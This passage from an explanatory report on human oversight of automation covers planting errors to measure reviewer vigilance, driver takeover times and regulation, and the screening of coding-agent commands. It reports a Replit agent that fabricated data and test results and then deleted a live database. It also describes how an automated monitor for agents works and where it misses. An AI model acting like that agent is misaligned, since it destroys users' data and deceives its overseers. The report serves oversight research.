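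Mukherjee and colleagues describe interviews by Chu and colleagues with 26 safety drivers, professionals who supervise self-driving cars during testing. The drivers learned where the software tended to fail, braked or steered before it could do so, took over early, and shared what they knew with one another. Because the software was defective and unpredictable, they had constant reminders to check it. This is consistent with the 1993 finding that people detected failures better when reliability varied. Professional drivers can still be inattentive, as the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, showed.

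Mukherjee and colleagues cite Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on technology and society, who pointed out that supervisors' workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. A test therefore needs to measure the person and the machine separately as well as together.

### Planting errors

A direct way to find out whether a supervisor notices errors is to plant some. Nuclear plants do something similar when they test their operators on simulated emergencies, and software engineers plant faults in programs to see whether their tests catch them. The procedure that Gan and Gan recommend for reviewers who work with an automated checker comes down to five steps:

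1. Specify the kind of error that matters and how soon the supervisor must catch it.
2. Collect new cases that independent experts have judged. If natural errors are too rare, plant known errors in cases that are otherwise correct.
3. Mix the error cases with clean ones and have the supervisor judge them, with the machine's usual help.
4. Record hits (error cases that the supervisor flags) and false alarms (clean cases that the supervisor flags).
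5. Repeat the test on comparable new cases without the machine's help, and score the machine's own output separately.

The test must include cases without errors, because a supervisor who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate on the planted errors. The planted errors must also resemble those that matter, because skill at finding one kind may not extend to another.

Planting errors to test a supervisor suits work that arrives as separate cases, such as scans, documents or software changes. Nobody can safely plant a steering fault on a public motorway, so tests of drivers need a simulator or a closed track. In these tests, how quickly the driver responds matters as much as whether the driver notices the fault.

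### Calculating d'

The sensitivity index d' (pronounced "d-prime") combines the two rates into a single score:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the point below which that percentage of the standard bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0, and z(5%) is −1.645.

The measure d' is based on a model in which each case arouses some degree of suspicion, and the supervisor flags it if the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for clean cases and another for error cases, and d' is the distance between the two peaks. A d' of zero means that the supervisor cannot tell errors from clean cases. A supervisor who becomes stricter catches more errors and raises more false alarms, but d' stays the same. The formula assumes that both curves have the same spread,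 and needs adjusting if they do not.

In Gan and Gan's example, a reviewer who raises false alarms on 5% of clean cases catches 50.0% of errors when working alone and 91.1% with an automated checker. The checker alone, with a d' (sensitivity) of 2.5, would catch about 80% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate.

| Who checks | False alarms | Errors caught | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 5% | 50.0% | 0 + 1.645 = 1.645 |
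| Machine alone | 5% | about 80% | 2.500 |
| Person with machine | 5% | 91.1% | 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993 |

If the person working alone accepted false alarms on 20% of clean cases, the hit rate would rise from 50.0% to 78.9%, but d' would still be 1.645. The person would be no better at telling good cases from bad and would send back four times as many clean ones.

The last row of the table shows the score the pair should achieve if the person uses the machine's evidence fully and the two sources of evidence are independent. This score is the square root of the sum of the two squared scores, √(1.645² + 2.5²), or about 2.993. If a pair scores well below this, the person may be deferring to the machine. If the person with the machine catches only 80% of errors, at the same 5% false-alarm rate, the person adds nothing to the machine's own performance. A smaller shortfall can occur without deference,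 because the person and the machine may rely on the same clues, or because the machine may report only "pass" or "fail", which gives the person less to work with than a graded score would.

### How many cases a test needs

A small test gives only a rough score. The usual approximation for the standard error of d', its typical sampling error, is the square root of

H(1 − H) / (N₁ × h₁²) + F(1 − F) / (N₂ × h₂²)

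where H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, N₁ and N₂ the numbers of error cases and clean cases, and h₁ and h₂ the heights of the bell curve at z(H) and z(F). For the reviewer working alone, with 100 cases of each kind, the first term is about 0.016 and the second about 0.045, which gives a standard error near 0.25. The 95% range for d' then runs from roughly 1.16 to 2.13. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that corresponds to catching anywhere from about 32% to 68% of errors.

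Such a test can show that the checker helps a great deal, since the gap between 1.645 and 2.993 is several times the standard error. It cannot reliably rank two reviewers of similar ability or detect a slight decline over a few months. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because 5% of 100 is only five false alarms, and two more or fewer would change the score noticeably. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. This is often the more practical improvement, because clean cases are usually easier to find than convincing errors.

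Another weakness of an announced test is that reviewers will probably look hard at every case when half contain errors and they know someone is watching. The score then measures whether they can recognise an error, but complacency concerns whether they look for errors on an ordinary day. To measure complacency, the organisation has to plant errors in normal work without warning, at close to the natural rate, and remove any that reviewers miss before they do harm. At one planted error per 200 cases, 100 results would require 20,000 cases, so most organisations would have to pool results from several reviewers.

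The same records can help separate the causes. If reviewers catch fewer errors as a shift goes on, vigilance is the likely problem. If they catch planted errors in an announced test but miss them in daily work, complacency is more likely. If they examine a case carefully and still pass an error that the machine passed, but catch similar errors when working without it, they are probably deferring to it. Poor results even without the machine suggest that they lack the necessary skill or have lost it.

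Regularly planting errors might also reduce complacency, because reviewers would keep encountering ones that the machine had missed, much as the people with the variable routine did in 1993. In that case, the good scores would last only as long as the planting continued.

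## Designing the takeover so that control can be returned in time

A supervisor who notices an error must correct it before it does harm, and an on-call driver must do so after a period of not watching at all. Both take control of a machine that is already moving. People vary widely in how long they need to do this, and they still need some of that time after they appear to be back in control.

### From the film to the steering wheel

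Suppose an on-call car is approaching roadworks it cannot handle while its driver watches a film. Returning control takes seven steps, most of which appear in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of scents and sounds as reminders:

1. **Detecting the need.** The car recognises that it is about to leave its operating domain, or that a part has failed.
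2. **Alerting.** It issues the takeover request.
3. **Looking back.** The driver looks up at the road and frees both hands.
4. **Understanding.** The driver works out where the other vehicles are and what the problem is.
5. **Deciding.** The driver chooses whether to brake, change lane or carry on.
6. **Acting.** The driver makes a first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals.
7. **Stabilising.** The driver settles the car into a steady speed and position.

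Takeover time is the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate movement. Many researchers measure it up to the point when the wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. The time budget is how long the car has before it reaches the obstacle or the edge of its domain. The first step, detection, largely sets that budget, since a car cannot warn of something it has not detected. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, therefore recommend longer-range sensors over new kinds of alarm, most of which they expect to save little time.

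In the few experiments that made the comparison, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual signal, which someone watching a film can easily miss. Holding a device made a similar difference, adding 1.33 seconds on average. One experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. It is therefore better for the driver to watch a film on the car's own screen than on a phone, and the car can also switch its own screen off.

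In supervised operation there may be no alert, so the driver has to detect the need as well.

### Out of the loop

Understanding and deciding are the difficult steps for someone who is out of the loop. Endsley and Kiris (1995) reported the best-known experiment on this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Their participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules. The level of automation ranged from none to full, with intermediate versions in which the person approved the program's choice or could veto it. Then the program failed and the participants had to decide alone.

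People whose awareness of the situation had dropped under automation took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. The loss was mainly in comprehension, as people had taken in the facts on the screen but had not worked out what they meant for the trip. Endsley and Kiris thought this was probably because people had shifted from active to passive processing, since a person choosing a route has to relate the facts to one another, while a person watching a program choose does not. If so, a rule that keeps drivers' eyes on the road will not by itself keep them actively processing what they see.

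The task was a simple laboratory one, and participants faced no consequences for deciding slowly, but the same difficulty has led to deaths in aircraft. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two co-pilots had to take control without warning, at night and near storms. The same fault had switched off the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling.

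Nothing else was seriously wrong. If the pilots had held the aircraft's attitude and engine power, it would have kept flying, and the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

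According to the BEA, the crew's surprise played a major part in the first loss of control, along with their lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. The stall warning made matters worse. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers rejected the readings, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

The manufacturer had planned for this handover. Battiste and colleagues cite it as typical of situations that engineers could not automate, for which the manual tells the pilot to take control. The crew also had far more time than any driver will get. But they did not know what had happened, and the many alarms in the cockpit did not make it clear. An alert that says only "take over" leaves a driver with the same problem on a smaller scale, because it does not indicate whether the danger is a lane closure ahead or a failed sensor.

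Better displays can help people catch up when they take over. In one of NASA's experiments on single-pilot airliners, 35 airline pilots worked at a ground station from which they could assist the pilot on board. Some had been following the flight before it got into trouble, while others joined only afterwards, with little more than a message that the flight needed help. Battiste and colleagues report no difference in performance between the groups, and suggest that the station's displays let the newcomers catch up quickly. However, the ground pilots were assisting a captain who was already flying the aircraft, so a slow start did not put the flight at risk. The experiment supports handing over to someone fresh when there are minutes to spare, but provides little evidence about handovers that must happen in ten seconds.

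### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of that range reflects how much time people had. Participants in one quick experiment braked for a bright red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average, while those in the slowest had a 60-second countdown. Drivers who are not in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel, so takeover time depends on how willing they are to hurry as well as how quickly they can take over.

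Drivers were also a full second faster at their second takeover in an experiment than at their first. Most experiments ask each person to take over several times, and almost all use simulators and people who know something will happen. A driver on the road who has gone months without a request is more like a participant facing their first. The published averages also leave out participants who never reacted, which makes the results look even better.

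Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers. In a simulated car travelling at 70 mph, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the car until it signalled them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and the newspaper readers were slower and their times varied more. The drivers had no deadline, so the slowest might have been able to take over sooner. But Eriksson warned that a short lead time, such as seven seconds, can make drivers swerve or brake harshly when nothing in the traffic requires it.

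Seven seconds is nonetheless a common choice. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers' recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. From a set of these recommendations they calculated that drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to begin acting and that the recommended budget left them another six. They would have the car set the budget afresh each time:

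time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over from what it can observe, such as the traffic, the driver's gaze and whether the driver's hands are free. It would then add a buffer to cover errors in the prediction and leave time for the manoeuvre itself. In one study that tried buffers from three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the chosen limit. More time is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

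A time budget that adapts to the driver is better than a fixed one, but it cannot exceed the time the car has before it reaches the obstacle. At 130 km/h, a car whose sensors first detect an obstacle 250 metres away will reach it in 6.9 seconds, even if it predicts that the driver will need longer to take over.

### Designing for the slowest drivers

Most drivers take over relatively quickly, but a few take much longer, so the average is a poor guide to who will be late. Zhang and colleagues stress that these outliers, with a sleeping driver as the extreme case, determine the risk of collision. They therefore decline to recommend a safe time budget based on their averages.

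If one driver in a hundred needs more than the time allowed, and 100,000 cars each issue one takeover request a day, a thousand drivers a day will be late. Experiments of the usual size cannot detect a failure rate this small. Even if all 26 people in a test respond in time, the true share of late drivers could be as high as about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a thousand will be late requires testing about 3,000 people, all of whom respond in time.

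A designer therefore cannot base the warning time on the average driver plus a margin, or on the slowest driver, because someone will always be slower. If the driver has not taken over after a certain time, the car has to manage without them.

### Hands on the wheel

Drivers can take over promptly and still steer poorly. In *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), experienced drivers supervised an automated car on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Across both drives, the 37 drivers with complete data needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane. When the switch-off was predictable, they steered more steadily after about the first ten seconds, and their gaze was less erratic.

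Not every takeover needs 40 seconds, because a car that wanders slightly in its lane is not necessarily in danger. But when a sensor detects a hand on the wheel, the driver has only begun to regain control, and a car that withdraws all its help at that moment does so when the driver's control is at its worst.

Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, combined 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, more wandering in the lane and moderately more crashes. The danger may be causing the fast reactions, since people react fastest when they are about to hit something. The review's findings also differ from those of Zhang and colleagues on some basic points. For example, it associates heavy traffic with quicker takeovers, while the earlier analysis found slower ones.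 Manufacturers should therefore be careful about adopting a figure for any one condition.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from recordings of 364 drivers using cars with supervised automation on real roads. They looked closely at 2,031 in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle in front when the automation disengaged. For each one they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the minimum came on average about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged.

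This is partly physics. A closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect, so these drivers may have intervened at a sensible moment. They were also supervising, so they should already have been watching, and in about two-thirds of takeovers with braking or steering they had begun to act before the automation disengaged. An on-call driver who had been watching a film would start later. Wang and Zhou conclude that the car should keep assessing collision risk after the handover, while the driver's braking builds up. That seems right, and the driver loses no authority if the car adds braking without resisting the driver's inputs.

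### What Regulation 157 asks of the car

UN Regulation 157, which covers on-call motorway driving, deals with several of these problems. Taking hold of the wheel is not enough to end a takeover request. The car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, unless the driver overrides the system by steering, braking or accelerating. Until one of these happens, the car keeps driving, although it may slow down.

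When the car can plan for an event, such as the end of the approved stretch of road, it must request a takeover early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The car usually waits ten seconds before beginning the safe stop, but it may begin at once if the failure is severe. As it stops, it switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

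The distances involved are long. At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second:

| Time | What takes this long | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | Average takeover time (Zhang and colleagues) | 98 m |
| 7 s | A common time budget in experiments | 253 m |
| 10 s | Usual minimum wait before the safe stop begins | 361 m |
| 15 s | Longest budget in the range that Liang and colleagues report | 542 m |
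| 25.7 s | Slowest unhurried takeover (Eriksson and Stanton) | 928 m |
| 35–40 s | Steady position in the lane (Merat and colleagues) | 1,264–1,444 m |

Braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. A car that holds its speed for the full ten seconds and then stops travels 524 metres after the request, so it must issue the request at least that far before a planned limit. A good map can give this much notice of a motorway exit, but not of a load that has just fallen off a lorry. In that case the car has to brake or swerve by itself, as the regulation requires when a collision is imminent, and the driver's response comes too late to matter. Ten seconds' notice therefore helps only if the problem can wait that long and the car keeps driving competently in the meantime.

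Takeovers are easier at low speed. From 60 km/h, the same ten seconds and the same gentle stop take about 200 metres, and the surrounding traffic is probably slow as well. That was the original limit in the regulation, which came into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations. RDW's *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority, describes the first version as mainly a traffic-jam assistant that stays in one lane. A revision in force since 4 January 2023 allows 130 km/h and lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the rule's amendments. At one meeting, the Swiss expert called the increase counterproductive, and the experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals (minutes on GlobalAutoRegs). In January 2026 a UN working party was considering further amendments to fit this and other vehicle rules to fully automated driving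 (GlobalAutoRegs).

### Should on-call driving exist at all?

Some developers decided early not to rely on drivers to take over. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, lent employees cars with an automated motorway driving system around 2013 and filmed them. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that people had put on make-up, used their phones and in one case fallen asleep at motorway speed. He said they found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening. The company dropped the product and worked only on cars that need no driver. Volvo also said at the time that it would skip level 3.

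The episode is only limited evidence against on-call driving, because Google had told its employees to watch the road and they were failing at supervised operation. An on-call driver is allowed to look at a phone. Defenders of level 3 can argue that it is a more honest arrangement than supervised operation, because it does not depend on attention that people are known not to give. However, Krafcik's remark about losing track applies fully to on-call driving, and so does the case of the sleeper, since an on-call driver must stay awake.

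Carmakers that built on-call systems relied on narrow domains and long warnings. Honda leased a small number of cars with such a system in Japan in 2021. Mercedes began selling its Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and BMW followed in 2024, both at first only for dense motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The makers' case is strong in a jam, because a driver who ignores the request to take over ends up in a stationary car among other slow cars, which is tolerable. The case does not carry over to 130 km/h, where the same failure can leave a car standing in a live lane with lorries approaching from behind.

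The case for on-call driving depends mostly on how well the car can stop safely without the driver. If it can always reach the hard shoulder by itself, a driver who responds late causes only inconvenience, and safety does not depend on the takeover request. But such a car is close to level 4, and the maker has little reason to keep the driver awake. If the car cannot do this, some people's safety depends on the slowest drivers, the group for which experiments provide the least evidence. On-call driving makes most sense between these two cases, in slow traffic or on well-mapped roads with shoulders, where makers can sell a system that still needs the driver in a few situations. So few of these cars have been on the road, mostly at low speed, that crash records cannot yet settle the question.

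Recent products suggest that carmakers see limited demand for on-call driving at high speed, or do not want the liability. The regulation has allowed it at 130 km/h for almost four years, yet drivers must supervise Mercedes' hands-free motorway system for that speed, which is due in Germany at the end of 2026 and later in the United States (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). They must also supervise its system for whole journeys, including city streets. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, calls this system "Level 2++" and praises the way drivers can nudge the car through awkward situations, but their job is still that of a level 2 driver. In South Korea, both Mercedes and BMW are fitting new models with the hardware for such systems, according to Ham Bong-kyun (2026) of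 the *Electronic Times*.

### Slower work and clustered errors

The supervisor of a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software largely by itself, seldom has to take over within ten seconds. But the agent can work for hours and make a series of small mistakes without asking for help, so the supervisor has to judge when to step in. Errors tend to cluster, so *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating recent errors as a reason to take over and a period without errors as a reason to hand control back.

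The clustering plausibly occurs because an agent builds on its earlier output, so a false statement can become the premise of the next step. In one recorded session, an agent tried to read a file from the wrong location although it had already found the right one, which Yan and colleagues call an action error. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had just seen the code that performs it. They call this a state error, meaning a mistaken understanding of the project. They also describe how a Replit coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. It had earlier fabricated data and test results, which might have prompted someone to revoke its access before the deletion.

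They describe the clustering with a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists also use for aftershocks. The expected rate of errors at any moment, called the intensity, is a constant background rate plus a contribution from every past error, which fades as time passes:

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ Σₖ φᵢⱼ(t − tⱼₖ)

Here λᵢ(t) is the rate of errors of type i at time t, μᵢ is the background rate, and tⱼₖ is the time of the k-th past error of type j. The function φᵢⱼ gives how much an error of type j raises the rate of type i errors after a given delay. An action error can therefore make both state errors and further action errors more likely. In the full model, more checking by the supervisor reduces these increases.

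Suppose, for example, that there is one type of error, with a background rate of 0.5 an hour. Each error raises the rate by 2 an hour, and that increase halves every ten minutes. The rate is 2.5 just after a first error and 1.0 twenty minutes later, when a second error would raise it to 3.0. A supervisor who steps in at 2.75 would let the first error pass and take over at the second. If the second error had come two hours after the first, the rate would have reached only about 2.5, and the agent would have kept control.

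To test whether past errors help predict later ones, Yan and colleagues fitted the Hawkes model to part of their data and tested it on the rest. The first dataset contained logs of coding agents, with 52 errors in the 78 test sessions. Compared with a similar model that ignored past errors, the Hawkes model improved the prediction of when errors occurred by 10.0 nats, a logarithmic measure of fit, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. This is equivalent to giving each error about a fifth more probability. In a second dataset, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, the gain was 4.2 nats per thousand decisions, with an interval from 1.9 to 7.0. The effect is probably real, but it is too small to predict a particular error.

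These results are exploratory. The error labels are provisional, the sessions are a selected sample, and the team tried other versions of the model before settling on the final test. Errors could also cluster without one causing the next, because some stretches of a project are harder than others. If so, taking over would often still be sensible, but correcting the first error would do less to prevent the second than the model assumes.

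The takeover rule has been tested only in simulation. Yan and colleagues trained a program to decide when to switch between an autonomous agent and a human assisted by AI, scoring it on project quality minus penalties for labour, risk and handovers. It scored 4.5 points higher than leaving the agent in charge throughout, which scored −98.1, and 1.4 points higher than keeping the human in charge throughout. When the human started in control, a version without the program's memory of when errors had occurred scored lower than keeping the human in charge.

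The best amount of supervision depended heavily on the assumptions. When the agent started in charge, the human held control for 0.9% of the time if errors led to few further errors, 46.4% at the standard setting and 73.6% if they led to many. Raising the fixed cost of the human from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard figure cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. An organisation that wanted to use the rule would first have to measure these quantities in its own work. The program sets only the probability of a switch at each moment, so it cannot replace an emergency stop, and Yan and colleagues treat restricted permissions as the first line of defence.

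The simulated supervisor learns of every error immediately, whereas real reviewers miss some errors and find others days later. The calculated rate leaves out errors nobody has noticed, so a complacent reviewer would record few or no errors for a long time. Under the rule, that record would justify giving the agent more freedom. Before relying on the rule, an organisation should plant errors to measure what share its reviewers catch.

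## Replacing human approval with automated checks in coding agents

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has planted errors in this way on a large scale. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their work, while screening software caught 89%. Anthropic now lets the software, rather than the user, judge most risky commands by default. Whether that is wise depends on how much user approval achieved and on what the software misses.

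### Three ways to run a coding agent

A coding agent issues commands that edit files, run programs and move or delete data. Suppose a developer tells one to clean up a project's old branches, which are parallel versions of the project's code. The agent finds several that look abandoned and prepares to delete them, including some on a server that colleagues use.

If the developer has chosen to approve each action, the agent shows the deletion command and waits for approval, which is step 5 on the ten-step scale. The drawback is that one session can produce hundreds of prompts.

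The developer can instead turn the prompts off, let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This is supervised operation, and the branches will be deleted unless the developer is watching and stops the agent in time.

Separate software could instead screen each command before it runs. It would block this deletion because the request was vague and the loss could be permanent. The developer would not have to watch, but would have to resume making decisions if the software kept blocking the agent. This is on-call operation and, as in on-call driving, the human is not alerted when the software fails to recognise a danger.

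Many users had largely stopped using approval prompts to control the agent before automated screening became the default. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of prompts, and that 62% had at some time bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative (a few involved both). For example, a prompt may show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script does.

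Asking a person to approve fewer of a coding agent's actions could be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires a little with every request, and finds that sending this reviewer every action can let more harm through than sending only some. Because the reviewer is hypothetical, the result shows that the effect is possible, but not how many requests would be best.

### What experienced users do

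Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked how users' habits changed with experience. In their first 50 sessions, users ran Claude Code with full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

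Anthropic interprets this as a change in users' strategy. New users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, because they can reject an action before it runs. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when they are needed.

The same figures could also mean that users simply come to trust the agent. Someone who has turned off approval prompts can correct the agent midway only by interrupting it, so interruptions could rise even if they corrected it less often overall. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

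The rise in auto-approval is good evidence of growing trust. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision, because it does not show what share of the agent's errors users caught. The comparison also involves unusual users, since anyone who reached 750 sessions did so within about five months of signing up.

Interviews cast some doubt on whether experienced users watch agents closely. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers supervised in four ways: they set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, monitored it as it ran, and reviewed the result. They rarely monitored, however, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Some found that they could not correct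 an agent once it had gone wrong, so they stopped it and started again with a better instruction.

Those interviews took place in mid-2025, and the developers mostly delegated small tasks that finished quickly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of 107 practitioners, found more intervention. In it, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and 52.3% said they checked the result afterwards. On permission prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true decline in care may be larger.

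Continuous watching also becomes less practical as agents improve. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. At that time, the evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR's figures measure how long the work would take a person, and the agent may finish much sooner.

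### Letting the agent ask

An agent can reduce the need for users to watch it by stopping when it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped this way more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops, asked the user to clarify a request in 13%, and sought approval before acting in 11%.

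Such questions have an advantage over a prompt for every command because they involve the user when there is something to decide. They work only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Developers seem to want roughly this kind of contact. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 engineers. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The team then built Hedwig, a coding agent that uses a developer's past approvals, refusals and corrections to learn when to ask. It asks more often about similar changes after several refusals concerning one file, and less often after repeated approvals.

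In a small test, the team gave Hedwig an invented history from a cautious developer and had it make 11 changes. A language model judged that four of them needed a check-in with the developer. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked about two of the four.

This method is weak because an approval may mean only that the user clicked. The test treated a history with at least 90% approvals as a preference for fewer check-ins, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts. So a complacent user would teach the agent to ask less, much as a complacent reviewer would skew the clustered-error model. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

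### How the screening works

Anthropic calls its screening "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a command passes through it:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later.
2. A fast filter answers yes or no to everything else, and leans towards blocking.
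3. If the filter objects, a slower check reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.
4. If the slower check also objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In a session with no user at the keyboard, it ends the process instead, which amounts to a safe stop.

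The screening software is a language model that assesses how dangerous a command is and whether the user authorised it. By default it blocks more than 20 kinds of action, such as permanently destroying data or skipping a safety check on shared systems, unless the user clearly asked for them. A request to clean up branches, for example, would not authorise a mass deletion. It should block a few kinds of action, including sending secrets outside the organisation, even when the user asks for them.

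The checking software receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the software to approve a command. The drawback is that the software sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a name or made it up.

Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, but adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. At that rate, 1,000 harmless actions would produce about four blocks, so a session that reaches 20 blocks probably has a real problem or a persistent misunderstanding. However, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the slower check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

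In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a user who asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that the system was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure.

The return to manual approval leaves the most contested decisions to a person who has not been following the work, and it uses the same kind of prompt that users approve 97% of the time. Users may pay more attention to a prompt that appears only after repeated blocks than to a routine one, but they still have to work out what the agent was trying to do.

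Screening became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week. By 12 November, screening was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), while non-interactive sessions still started with manual approval. The August study, which supplied the main evidence for the change, covered only Claude Code.

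### The test with 1,053 testers

For that study, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it would measure. Each worked in a prepared coding environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The software judged the same commands.

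The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The software alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. Requiring a person to approve every command as well would have stopped six more, for a total of 943, or 89.6%. The remaining 110 would still have got through.

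People also caught a smaller share of the commands that the software missed (5.2%) than of those it blocked (14.6%), so the same commands were probably hard for both. A reviewer who caught half of the software's 116 misses would have raised the total caught to about 94.5%. A second check by a person is therefore worth having only if that person reads far more carefully than these testers did.

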